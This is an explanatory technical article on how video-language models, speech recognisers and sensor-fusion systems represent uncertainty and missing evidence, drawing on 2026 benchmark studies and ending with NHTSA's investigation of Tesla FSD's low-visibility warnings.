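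The stronger argument for explicit beliefs is that other software can use them. Uncertainty that exists only in a network's internal features is hard to inspect or calibrate, and a planner cannot use it directly. If a planner needs the probability that someone is standing behind a parked van, a network that outputs only the boxes of visible people does not provide it, however accurate its boxes are. Engineers could add an output for that probability to an end-to-end network, but they would have to check its calibration against recorded outcomes, as they would for a Kalman filter.

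## Answering questions about video that may not show the answer

A vision-language model that answers questions about a recording usually makes no explicit estimate of what is in the parts it did not receive. Given a few dozen frames and the question "where did she put the mug?", it normally answers even if no frame shows the mug. Evidence is insufficient when the video, or the frames sampled from it, do not settle the question. Misreading evidence that is present, such as mistaking the sink for a washing-up bowl in a clear frame, is a different problem.

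In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) separate three things that a single confidence value tends to mix: whether the evidence has arrived, how strongly the model favours its answer, and whether the answer is right. In their example, a model must name an object's colour before the object enters a live stream. The model can be confident, and even right, without any evidence from the video, because such objects usually have that colour. Once the object appears, the model has the evidence but may still misread it.

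### What frame sampling leaves out

Suppose a model receives 32 evenly spaced frames from a one-hour recording. The frames are 112.5 seconds apart, so a two-second event at a random moment has a 1.8% chance (2 / 112.5) of appearing in one of them. With 320 frames the chance is 18%. To be certain of catching the event, the model would need a frame at least every two seconds, or 1,800 frames.

The model's chance of answering correctly then depends almost entirely on how well it can guess:

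P(correct) = P(shown) × P(correct | shown) + P(not shown) × P(correct | not shown)

If the model is right 95% of the time when a frame shows the event, and guesses among four options otherwise, its accuracy is 0.018 × 0.95 + 0.982 × 0.25, or about 26%. Its confidence can be much higher. A tidy kitchen and a woman walking towards the sink may be enough for it to give "in the sink" a probability of 0.9. If people in such scenes use the sink 90% of the time, that probability is well calibrated. But it reflects what people usually do in such scenes, so someone who wants to know what happened in this kitchen would be wrong to treat it as an observation.

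*Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin et al., 2026) measured how frame sampling affects accuracy on questions about television episodes. Each question asked in what order a named character changes outfits and offered five possible orders. Open models received 16 evenly spaced frames per episode, about 73 seconds apart for *The Big Bang Theory* and 155 seconds apart for the longer *Castle*. The researchers then replaced these frames with one from each interval in which annotators had marked an outfit. On *Castle*, the accuracy of InternVL2-8B rose from 29.6% to 50.0% and that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 28.6% to 47.9%. On *The Big Bang Theory*, neither model improved.

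So the evenly spaced frames from *Castle* often lacked the evidence, but even with better frames both models got about half of the questions wrong. Another test suggests that models also have trouble reading the evidence because they can largely ignore whom the question is about, which more frames will not fix. When Al-Ratrout and colleagues changed the character's name in the question but left the video and options unchanged, three open models changed their answers in only 4% to 31% of cases. They reacted more when the new name belonged to a character of the other gender.

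### Evidence that is present but misread

Comparing text and video options isolates this second kind of failure more cleanly. In *Not Another Text Benchmark*, Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 1,108 questions about what happens immediately before or after an action in a short household video. The model was given the whole video, so the answer was in the recording. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 73.9% of the time when the options were written as text, but only 30.0% when they were short sequences of frames, where guessing would give 25%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 25.8% with video options.

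The two models failed in different ways. In its reasoning before answering, Gemini often described the events correctly but missed that a sequence ran backwards, or settled on option B and then output C. Qwen listed events from the main video, about 66% of them correctly, and chose an answer without examining the options.

Some of the gap comes from the task. The wrong video options included the right frames in reverse order, while the matching text options described scenes from other videos. Harder text options lowered Gemini's score only to 71.5%, but people scored only 44% with video options, so the video version is hard for people too. In a test with simulated stacks of blocks, Gemini did better with video options (69.6%) than with captions another model had made from them (45.1%). A confidence threshold tuned on text options therefore may not suit a system that has to choose among clips.

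Chakraborty and colleagues also tested whether models report seeing things they were never shown. They cut the moment of contact, such as a shoe leaving a foot, from 20 videos, then showed models the missing frame and asked whether it had been in the video. No model exceeded 60% accuracy across the cut and uncut versions, while people scored 80% and guessing would score 50%. Gemini wrongly answered "yes" much more often than Qwen. With so few videos, small differences between models mean little, but the experiment suggests that a model asked to confirm it has seen enough may infer the missing moment and report it as seen.

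### Five ways to obtain a confidence

Researchers take confidence from video-language models in several ways, which measure different things.

| Source | Procedure | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities | Apply a softmax to the scores for the letters A to E | Preference among the listed options |
| Repeated sampling | Generate several answers, or vary the frames, and count matches | Stability of the answer |
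| Stated confidence | Ask for a number along with the answer | Whatever the number turns out to track when compared with outcomes |
| Option to decline | Add "cannot be determined" to the choices | A yes-or-no verdict, with no probability attached |
| Agreement between models | Ask different models the same question | How widely the answer is shared |

Rescaling the probabilities of the answer options to sum to 1 can hide signs that the video doesn't show the answer. Suppose a model gives 0.30 to the letter B, 0.02 to the other letters together, and 0.68 to replies that begin in some other way, such as "The video does not show". Rescaling raises B's probability from 0.30 to 0.94, which is the probability of B if the model must name one of the letters.

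### Does a higher threshold lower the error?

In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence can be used to control its error rate. Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. The system discarded answers with confidence below a threshold. Ortiz first supplied 15 to 18 frames per video and then only 6.

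| Minimum confidence | Share acted on, 15–18 frames | Error, 15–18 frames | Share acted on, 6 frames | Error, 6 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 23.6% | 97.3% | 27.4% |
| 0.63 | 87.7% | 17.9% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% | 53.7% | 9.3% |

Raising the threshold lowered the error rate at every step. At 0.92, the error rate was 1.9%, but the model answered only 17.3% of questions. The best threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The threshold gives only coarse control because the model mostly stated a few round values, such as 0.7 and 0.9. Moving it from 0.63 to 0.71 removed a quarter of all answers, while moving it from 0.71 to 0.83 changed almost nothing. The 9.4% error rate is based on 18 mistakes in 191 answers, so its 95% interval is roughly 6% to 14%.

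Ortiz concludes that this control is "not epistemic", because removing two thirds of the frames left the median confidence at 0.9. The table supports a milder conclusion. Confidence should track the chance that an answer is right, and the number of frames matters only as far as it affects that chance. Removing frames raised the overall error by 3.8 percentage points and lowered the average stated confidence by 2.8 points. At a fixed threshold, the system answered fewer questions and its error stayed the same, as a user of the threshold would want. Ortiz acknowledges that many videos are redundant enough for the remaining frames to suffice.

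The results by question type give more reason for concern. For descriptive questions at the 0.71 threshold, the system acted on 81% of cases with either number of frames, but the error rose from 7.4% to 13.6%. For temporal questions, the error fell from 17.0% to 7.5% because the system declined more of them. The average stayed steady because changes in opposite directions offset each other, though each group had only 100 questions.

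Ortiz also collected option probabilities with a separate prompt and showed the model only the first or second half of each video. With all the frames, the average probability of the chosen option was 0.871 and accuracy was 82.4%, a gap of 4.7 points. With six frames from the first half, the probability was 0.861 and accuracy was 77.3%, a gap of 8.8 points. The second half gave a gap of 8.5 points. Removing half of the recording barely changed the model's option probabilities. An engineer who chooses a threshold on full recordings needs to check it again before using it on partial ones, with separate results for each type of question.

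### What agreement adds

Disagreement between models might indicate missing evidence even when one model's confidence does not. In *Target-Checked Reliability Score Refinement for Video Question Answering*, Ren and Chandra (2026) collected option probabilities from three open models, each given four selections of frames: one evenly spaced, one slightly shifted, one denser and one in reverse order. They trained a small classifier to predict from these twelve responses whether the original answer was correct. The classifier changed only the answer's reliability score, not the answer itself.

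Ren and Chandra trained the classifier on labelled questions about half of the new videos and tested it on the other half. They kept the model's own probability wherever the labelled half gave no firm evidence that the classifier improved on it.

| Average over three models | HERBench, before | HERBench, after | Perception Test, before | Perception Test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.716 | 0.799 | 0.767 | 0.844 |
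| ECE | 0.185 | 0.047 | 0.129 | 0.074 |
| Brier score | 0.259 | 0.180 | 0.205 | 0.154 |
| Error when acting on half | 37.3% | 30.8% | 14.8% | 8.3% |

Most of the gain came from comparing models. Comparing one response from each of the three models lowered the error, averaged over every possible share of answers acted on, by 14.1% on HERBench and 18.3% on Perception Test. Comparing a single model's responses to four frame selections lowered it by 1.7% on each. The single model mostly repeated its mistakes when the frames changed, much as a detector does across successive frames.

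The method needs about a thousand labelled questions for each new kind of video. Ren and Chandra had tried to avoid labels by checking whether new videos resembled the old ones, but on one large benchmark this gained almost nothing on average and made one model's ranking worse. The final version still ranked answers worse, on average, on two of HERBench's twelve tasks, by 18.6% on one that involved verifying and arranging scenes and by 0.9% on one that involved locating several people or objects.

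Agreement between models can also be misleading. Ren and Chandra made 178 questions from videos that contradict common expectations, for example by reversing an ordinary physical event. All three models gave the same answer to 65.2% of these questions, and 85.3% of those unanimous answers were wrong. The error rate for unanimous answers was 31.2% on ordinary videos with clear evidence and 16.5% on videos with key evidence hidden, where reviewers had labelled whether the remaining evidence was sufficient. Doubling the frames from 8 to 16 changed accuracy on the contradictory videos by at most about one percentage point. These videos showed the answer, so the errors came from the models' shared bias toward the expected outcome, not from missing evidence.

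### Giving the model a way to decline

The simplest remedy is to offer an explicit option to decline. Al-Ratrout and colleagues added the choice "I cannot determine this from the video" to 129 questions about outfits in *The Big Bang Theory*. The questions already included an "I don't know" choice.

| Model | Accuracy without the added option | Share of questions where it chose the added option |
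|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 38.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.2% | 11.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 23.3% | 0% |

Al-Ratrout and colleagues report that Qwen still got 50.4% of its committed answers wrong when it had the option not to answer, but their other figures suggest an error rate of 57%. They report that its accuracy on the questions it answered rose by 5.8 points, which means it got 43% of them right. That would be 65 errors in 114 answers. Because 65 is 50.4% of all 129 questions, the reported rate may include the questions Qwen didn't answer. On either figure, the option removed few of the mistakes.

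These are older open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The study included Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 61.2%, but did not give it the added option.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, tested newer systems, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their benchmark, ClueProbe, has 1,721 questions about 598 silent clips of up to a minute. Annotators sorted the questions into three levels. The video shows the answer to 661 questions, which the system should answer. For another 429, the video does not show the answer but contains a clue that narrows it down, so the system should guess and use a word such as "probably". For example, finished flooring beside a scraped patch suggests what work will follow. For the other 631, the video contains no clue to the answer, so the system should refuse.

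Each model answered the questions under a plain prompt and under a three-way prompt that allowed all of these responses. The table shows the share of appropriate responses at each level.

| Model and prompt | Correct answer when the video settles it | Correct hedged guess when clues narrow it | Refusal when nothing bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra, plain | 97.7% | 3.3% | 47.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, three-way | 92.4% | 49.8% | 78.0% |
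| Gemini 3.8 Flash, plain | 96.7% | 2.1% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, three-way | 95.7% | 24.3% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, plain | 88.6% | 0.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, three-way | 89.3% | 1.6% | 86.8% |

Current models thus decline much more readily than those in the character-tracking study, at least on these easier clips and when the prompt invites it. They handle partial evidence less well. Under the plain prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra gave the answer the clue supported for 85.5% of questions in the middle group, but almost always stated it as fact. Under the three-way prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to answer 34.8% of those questions, so those responses made no use of the clue.

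Wording affected the results more than it should have. With no video and a plain prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra refused only 5.2% of the unanswerable questions, far fewer than with an unhelpful video. Refusal rates also depended on why the evidence was missing. Seven of the eight open models refused least often when the answer lay before or after the clip, a case that overlaps with recognising an unfinished action. The two proprietary models and the largest open one refused least often when the relevant object was in view but too small or blurred to identify.

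Training can change this behaviour, but it can easily make a model refuse too often. *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?* (2025) introduced training data for rejecting questions that go beyond a video's content, with explanations of why they are unanswerable. Zhang, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B in two ways that differed only in the target response for the middle group. The model trained to refuse these questions refused 91.6% of them, but also 15.7% of the questions that the video did answer. Training the model to give hedged guesses instead raised appropriate guesses from 1.6% to 40.4% under the three-way prompt. False refusals of answerable questions stayed near 2%, but accuracy on those questions fell from 89.3% to 84.4%.

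Zhang, Liu and colleagues infer that the models detect the evidence but have not been trained to judge whether it is enough to answer the question. The fine-tuning result supports this, because fine-tuning left the image-processing part of the network unchanged. A hedge such as "probably" does not give a numerical probability, and ClueProbe does not test whether guesses containing that word are right more often than not.

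### Whether the model registers that evidence has arrived

If models mainly need their output trained to judge whether a video contains enough evidence, the information for that judgment should already exist inside the network. Ben-Ami and colleagues looked for it with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations without changing the model. They labelled a stretch of video "ready" when it contained all the evidence that annotators had timestamped for the question, and "not ready" when it contained none. The labels did not depend on the model's answer.

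The most informative test used 1,208 sets of two questions and two clips from the same video, with each clip containing the evidence for one of the questions. The pixels alone could not reveal which pairs were ready, meaning that the clip contained the evidence needed to answer the question. AUROC, the chance that a ready pair scores higher than one that is not ready, was 0.727 for the probe and 0.588 for the model's confidence. Changing only the question reversed the probe's reading in 66.1% of cases. In a separate comparison of the study's seven models, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.733 to 0.905. It was still 0.722 on questions the main model had answered wrongly, so the probe detects more than whether an answer is correct.

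The researchers then used the probe to decide when to answer. One rule waited until a fixed deadline, then returned the answer from the moment with the highest readiness score so far. A related rule could stop early. For the same duration of video, these rules were up to 9.75 percentage points more accurate than using confidence alone. The gain varied widely with how much a later answer could improve on an earlier one.

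A probe score ranks moments but is not yet a probability that the evidence is present. With an AUROC of 0.73, the probe still makes many errors, and training it requires videos with timestamped evidence. These timestamps are imperfect because viewers can sometimes infer an answer before the marked interval. To check them, three raters viewed 900 screens of frames that the model had received and judged whether each screen was sufficient to answer the question. The model was 16.5 to 36.9 points more accurate on screens that the raters considered sufficient, depending on the dataset.

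### Human judgements as targets

A yes-or-no label for whether a video contains enough evidence to answer a question doesn't show how strongly the evidence supports an answer. For example, footage of cracked walls and the sound of sirens make severe earthquake damage likely but don't prove it. *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) defines a task, UMUI, in which a model receives text, audio, video or a combination and outputs the probability that a claim is true. Four annotators gave such probabilities for 2,526 video-claim pairs on ten topics, such as the Notre-Dame fire and Hurricane Irma. In a pilot, their agreement was 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

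The accompanying model, CLUE, has 3 billion parameters. A larger model produced CLUE's training labels for video and audio, because human labels at that scale cost too much. The larger model judged each claim five times, and the researchers averaged the results. On a small test set, averaging raised one candidate model's accuracy on a true-or-false version of the task from 66% to 86%.

CLUE's vocabulary includes 100 special tokens, each standing for a level of probability. For a label of 0.7, training spreads the target over the tokens around 0.7 in a narrow bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. When the model is in use, its output is the average level, weighted by the probabilities of the tokens:

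p̂ = Σᵢ level(i) × P(tokenᵢ)

If the tokens for 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 receive weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the output is the weighted average, 0.67. A second version of CLUE writes the number as ordinary text. The table shows the mean squared difference from the annotators' probabilities, where lower is better.

| Model | Video | Audio | Audio and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE, special tokens | 0.078 | 0.084 | 0.079 |
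| CLUE, written number | 0.101 | 0.034 | 0.098 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, 7 billion parameters | 0.141 | 0.143 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters | 0.105 | n/a | n/a |

CLUE's estimates were closer to the annotators' than those of much larger models, but its error of 0.078 still corresponds to a typical difference of 28 percentage points. Qwen3-VL was more accurate than CLUE at plain true-or-false judgements from video (81.1% against 74.6%).

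The formula resembles the Brier score, but it compares the model's probability with the annotators' probability instead of with whether the claim is true. If the annotators give 0.7 to each of a hundred claims and 95 are true, a model that also outputs 0.7 gets a perfect score even though it is poorly calibrated. Annotators could also use background knowledge, so their probabilities reflect both what the video shows and what they already believed.

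The prompts for the baseline models, which refer to "the annotation task", use 0% to mean either that the video contradicts the claim or that it does not relate to the claim. If a video shows nothing about the cause of a fire, "the fire began in the roof" and "the fire did not begin in the roof" would therefore both score 0%, although the probabilities that they are true must sum to 100%. If the annotators used the same scale, their numbers measure how far the video supports a claim, and a user cannot tell from a score of zero whether the video contradicts the claim or does not relate to it.

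Human judgements remain a reasonable target when nobody will ever learn the outcome, or when the aim is to report what a recording supports. Ben-Ami and colleagues found an accuracy gap between screens that raters considered sufficient and the rest, which shows that such judgements can predict accuracy. UMUI's claims concern public events, many of which researchers could verify independently. If researchers recorded whether each claim was true, and separately whether the video addressed it, they could test calibration in a way that the current scores do not allow.

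## Audio, and sensors that degrade or disagree

A speech recogniser can transcribe words that nobody spoke, much as a video model can name a place for the mug that no frame shows. Modern recognisers turn sound into text one token at a time and compute a probability for each token, given the sound and the text so far:

P(text | audio) = P(w₁ | audio) × P(w₂ | w₁, audio) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁, audio)

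Engineers usually compute a speech recogniser's confidence in a word as the product, average or minimum of the probabilities of the word's tokens. For a whole utterance they average the log-probabilities, because the product shrinks as the text gets longer. Some recognisers keep several competing transcripts, and a word's confidence is then the total probability of the transcripts that contain it at that point in the audio. If "turn left" has a probability of 0.5, "turn left here" 0.2 and "turn lift" 0.3, the word "left" has a confidence of 0.7.

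Confidence in a word and confidence in an utterance are probabilities of different events. If each of 20 words is right with probability 0.95, independently, the whole transcript is right only 36% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, for example when a lorry passes, so perfect transcripts are usually more common than this. Neither number accounts for words that the recogniser left out. If it drops "not" from "do not lift the box", every remaining word can be correct and have high confidence.

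To check calibration, researchers align a speech recogniser's output with a human transcript and mark each recognised word as right or wrong. They can then correct the confidence scores with temperature scaling, or train a small classifier to predict which words are wrong.

### Fluent text from silence

During silence or steady noise, the audio provides no evidence for one word over another, so the probabilities come mostly from what the recogniser has learned about language. For example, a recogniser trained on video subtitles might be given silence and output "thanks for watching everyone", with token probabilities of 0.3, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95. The average log-probability is −0.35, equivalent to a typical token probability of 0.70. Only the first token's probability is low. The others are high because those words often follow one another.

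A default rule in Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, illustrates the problem. Whisper separately estimates the probability that a stretch of audio contains no speech. If that probability exceeds 0.6, the software discards the text, unless the text's average log-probability is above −1. It would therefore keep the invented sentence even if the no-speech probability were 0.99. The exception protects quiet speech that wrongly gets a high no-speech probability. Another default check flags text that compresses unusually well, which catches repetition but not a single ordinary sentence.

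Engineers can use a separate speech detector to remove silence before transcription, though music or distant chatter may still get through. They can also compare the transcript's probability given the recording with its probability given silence. For the invented sentence, the two would be nearly equal, showing that the recording had almost no effect on the transcript.

### How well audio-language models judge what they hear

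An audio-language model takes sound and text and produces text, so it can answer questions about noises as well as speech. Zhang and colleagues, whose CLUE model appeared in the previous section, also tested existing models on sound alone. In one test, the models judged whether written claims followed from clips in Clotho, a collection of captioned sound recordings. In another, they judged claims about public events from the soundtracks of videos. The models first answered yes or no, then gave a probability, which the researchers compared with the annotators'.

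| Model (7 billion parameters each) | Accuracy, Clotho | Accuracy, event soundtracks | Mean squared difference from annotators, event soundtracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 48.9% | 18.7% | 0.499 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 48.7% | 34.7% | 0.626 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 50.1% | 66.6% | 0.143 |

All three were close to guessing on Clotho. Answering 0.5 to every claim would give a mean squared difference of at most 0.25, so the probabilities from the two audio-only models were worse than a constant 0.5. Accuracy far below 50% on a yes-or-no task also suggests a strong bias towards one answer rather than random guessing.

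CLUE, which has 3 billion parameters, scored above 95% on Clotho, so a small model can do the task. However, CLUE was trained on Clotho clips, and the other models were not. The models also had to answer every claim, so the tests do not measure whether a model could have improved its results by declining some.

### Combining two sensors

Sensor fusion combines measurements from several sensors into one estimate. If the sensors' errors are independent and average zero, the inverse-variance rule gives the weighted average with the smallest variance. For readings z₁ and z₂ with variances σ₁² and σ₂²:

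estimate = (z₁/σ₁² + z₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

variance = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The Kalman filter's correction step is the same calculation, with the prediction in place of one sensor. Under these assumptions, adding a poor sensor never makes the estimate worse. Combining a sensor that has a standard deviation of 1 m with one that has 3 m gives a standard deviation of 0.95 m. But a plain average, which weights the two readings equally, has a standard deviation of 1.58 m, which is worse than using the better sensor alone.

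Suppose two range sensors, each with a standard deviation of 1 m, read 10 m and 14 m. The rule gives 12 m with a standard deviation of 0.71 m, which is lower than either sensor's. As with the Kalman filter, the readings do not affect the variance, so the standard deviation would be the same if both sensors had read 12 m. But the difference between two such readings should have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41 m, and the 4 m gap is 2.8 times that.

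| Method | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance rule | 12 m | 0.71 m |
| Conflict test, then a larger variance | 12 m | 2.0 m |
| Conflict test, then two hypotheses | 10 m or 14 m | 1.0 m around each, 2.2 m overall |
| Covariance intersection, equal weights | 12 m | 1.0 m |
| Learned reliability, second sensor judged poor | 10.4 m | 0.95 m |

### What a conflict test can establish

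A conflict test squares the difference between the readings and divides by the variance expected for that difference:

(14 − 10)² / (1 + 1) = 8

With two working sensors, this number exceeds 3.84 in 5% of cases and reaches 8 in about 0.5%. That 0.5% is the chance of such a gap when both sensors work, which is different from the chance that both sensors work given such a gap. For example, if one pair of readings in a thousand involves a faulty sensor, and half of all faults produce a gap of at least 4 m, only about 10% of such gaps come from a fault. A vehicle that compares ten independent pairs per second would see a gap this large about every 21 seconds with both sensors working, so engineers usually look for a conflict that persists.

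The test does not identify the faulty sensor, so the software needs another source, such as a third sensor or a prediction from earlier readings. If the tracker had predicted 10.2 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the reading of 14 m would lie 3.4 standard deviations from the prediction, and the reading of 10 m would lie only 0.2 standard deviations from it. The prediction helps only if it did not come from the faulty sensor.

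When no other source is available, a simple remedy is to multiply the fused variance by the test value. This raises the standard deviation from 0.71 m to 2.0 m, so the estimate's range reaches both readings. But the estimate still puts the most probability at 12 m, where neither sensor places the object.

Keeping two hypotheses avoids this. If exactly one sensor is faulty, and each is equally likely to be, the belief has peaks at 10 m and 14 m. Suppose a car needs 11 m to stop. The inverse-variance rule gives an 8% chance that the obstacle is closer than that, while the two-hypothesis belief gives 42%.

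### Covariance intersection

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced covariance intersection in the 1990s for estimates whose errors may be correlated by an unknown amount. It scales down the information in each estimate before adding them. Write P₁ and P₂ for the two variances, or covariance matrices, and choose a weight ω between 0 and 1:

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

estimate = P(ωP₁⁻¹z₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹z₂)

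When both variances are 1, the reported variance is 1 for any ω. Weighting the sensors equally gives an estimate of 12 m, whose true variance is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The true variance is 0.5 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical, so a reported variance of 1 is never too small. The same holds in several dimensions, provided neither input understates its own uncertainty.

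In one dimension, covariance intersection is never more precise than the best single sensor. It helps more when the sensors have different strengths. Suppose a radar locates an object to within 0.3 m in distance but 3 m sideways, and a camera does the reverse. Covariance intersection with equal weights locates the object to within 0.42 m in both directions. If the sensors' errors were known to be independent, combining the measurements would give 0.30 m.

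The variance from covariance intersection does not depend on the readings either, so it does not reflect the conflict. Positive correlation makes a 4 m gap harder to explain. If ρ were 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference would be 1 m and the gap would be four standard deviations. More likely, at least one sensor has a larger error than its stated variance allows, which violates the assumption behind covariance intersection. A related method, covariance union, enlarges the variance until it accommodates both estimates. Here it gives 12 m with a standard deviation of 2.2 m, the same overall spread as the two hypotheses.

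### Learned reliability weights

Instead of a fixed variance, a neural network can estimate each sensor's variance from its current input. A common training loss for a reading with error e is

½ log σ² + e² / (2σ²)

The first term penalises a variance that is larger than the error warrants, and the second penalises one that is too small. The average loss is lowest when σ² equals the mean squared error on similar inputs.

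If the 14 m reading comes from a camera facing the sun, the network might raise the camera's standard deviation to 3 m. The estimate then moves to 10.4 m, with a standard deviation of 0.95 m, and the test value falls from 8 to 1.6, so the conflict largely disappears. That is a good result if glare caused the error. But if the network raises the accurate sensor's standard deviation to 3 m instead, the estimate becomes 13.6 m, also with a standard deviation of 0.95 m.

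Many fusion networks instead learn attention weights that sum to 1. These weights show only how much to rely on each sensor relative to the others. A muddy camera and a lidar in thick fog could each receive 0.5, as could two sensors in perfect conditions. A network that outputs variances can assign a high variance to both degraded sensors, but only for kinds of degradation it has learned to recognise.

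### Noise, degradation, loss and contradiction

A sensor's output can mislead in four ways, which leave different signs.

| Condition | Example | What can detect it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Small random errors in range | Comparison with known positions; learned variances | Errors shared across readings do not average out |
| Degradation | Glare, fog, wind across a microphone | Image or sound quality checks; learned reliability | Unfamiliar conditions may look normal |
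| Loss | A disconnected camera | Missing or old timestamps | A frozen or blank image may count as a valid reading |
| Contradiction | Radar and camera give different distances | A conflict test | The sensors may be wrong together |

Sensor degradation is difficult to handle because it often removes measurements instead of shifting them. If a camera fails to detect a lorry in fog, it gives no distance for a conflict test to compare with the radar's. The tracker must account for the missed detection when estimating the probability that the lorry exists. In thick fog, a miss should lower that probability only slightly, as it should when a passing van hides an object.

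Cameras, radar and lidar fail under partly different conditions, which is the main argument for combining them. Cameras can capture signs and lane markings but work poorly in glare and darkness. Radar measures distance and speed through fog, but measures direction less precisely. Lidar measures shapes precisely but loses range when fog or spray scatters its light. Fog can therefore impair the camera and the lidar together, and when it does, the absence of obstacles in both outputs is weak evidence that the road is clear.

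Corruption tests simulate such conditions, or remove a sensor, and measure the loss of accuracy. They should also check whether the reported uncertainty grows enough. Roberts and colleagues checked this for camera tracking, but they retrained the detectors for each condition, so an unexpected condition would be a harder test. Tests of fusion networks must corrupt each sensor separately and then several at once, because a network can score well when any one sensor is impaired and still fail in fog, which impairs several together.

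### When sound and pictures meet

Fusion also applies to labels and words. Suppose an audio recogniser, hampered by wind noise, gives "bat" a probability of 0.35, "cat" 0.45 and "mat" 0.20. The speaker's lips close, as they do for "bat" and "mat" but not "cat", so a lip-reading model gives the three words 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. If the words are equally common and the two models' errors are independent, multiplying and rescaling gives 0.54, 0.15 and 0.31. The video corrects the audio's first choice, "cat", but doesn't help distinguish "bat" from "mat". If the footage is dubbed, the same multiplication combines one person's voice with another's lips and may still produce a confident answer.

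General multimodal models learn from data how to combine channels, and more input does not always help them. On claims about public events, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni was right 66.6% of the time with sound, 50.5% with pictures and 45.2% with both. The version of CLUE with special tokens scored 70.2% with sound, 74.6% with pictures and 70.1% with both. The three sets of claims may differ somewhat, because annotators marked which channels informed each judgement.

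If F1 has its usual meaning for the "true" class, the accuracy and F1 figures for CLUE's different training mixtures imply that roughly 73% to 81% of the claims in the combined test were true. A program that always answered "yes" would then have classified the claims more accurately than both models. One of CLUE's alternative training mixtures reached 79.4% accuracy, but with a larger error in its probabilities (0.136 against 0.079).

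*FUSE* (2026), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, combines two sources of uncertainty in a multimodal model's answer. The first is ambiguity in the input, which the method estimates from embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the image and text inside a model. The second is variation in meaning among the model's answers, so "red" and "it is red" count as the same answer. A Bayesian formula combines the two into a single number. The paper reports better uncertainty estimates than the baselines and state-of-the-art calibration.

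*FUSE* treats ambiguity as aleatoric and variation among answers as epistemic, but ambiguity can itself make answers vary. For example, if an image shows a red mug and a blue mug, a model asked "what colour is the mug?" may sometimes answer red and sometimes blue. A formula that assumed ambiguity and variation were independent would count the ambiguity twice, as the inverse-variance rule does with shared sensor errors. A robot also cannot tell from a single number whether to move its camera, ask which mug the person means or use another model. And if a model consistently ignores one of two contradictory inputs, its answers may not vary at all.

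### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

On 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras to see the road and needs a person to supervise it. NHTSA is investigating whether FSD detects when glare, fog or airborne dust impairs its cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time.

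Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes chief executive Elon Musk as saying that cameras had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. A badly weighted sensor can have that effect, as the plain average above shows. With correct weights, a noisier radar should still help, especially when glare makes the camera the worse of the two. It is hard to know when to change the weights, and a camera-only system still needs to know when its cameras have become unreliable so that it can hand over to the driver.

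When Tesla made the change, it also introduced software to detect degraded visibility. By the time the preliminary evaluation ended on 18 March 2026, the regulator had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired visibility, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar environments, and in each crash FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

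Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. It concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. The regulator did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. In April 2025, Tesla said publicly that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Tesla also described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the regulator believes these limits may have led to under-reporting.

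NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a stage that often precedes a recall, according to Jalopnik. NHTSA raised the number of vehicles in the case from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754 and listed six more incidents to examine. The agency expressed concern about both the original and the updated detection software.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise. For those it can, NHTSA asked how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it, and the alert. It also requested the confidence threshold that triggers each alert, and counts of correct detections, false alarms and misses for two versions of the detection software.

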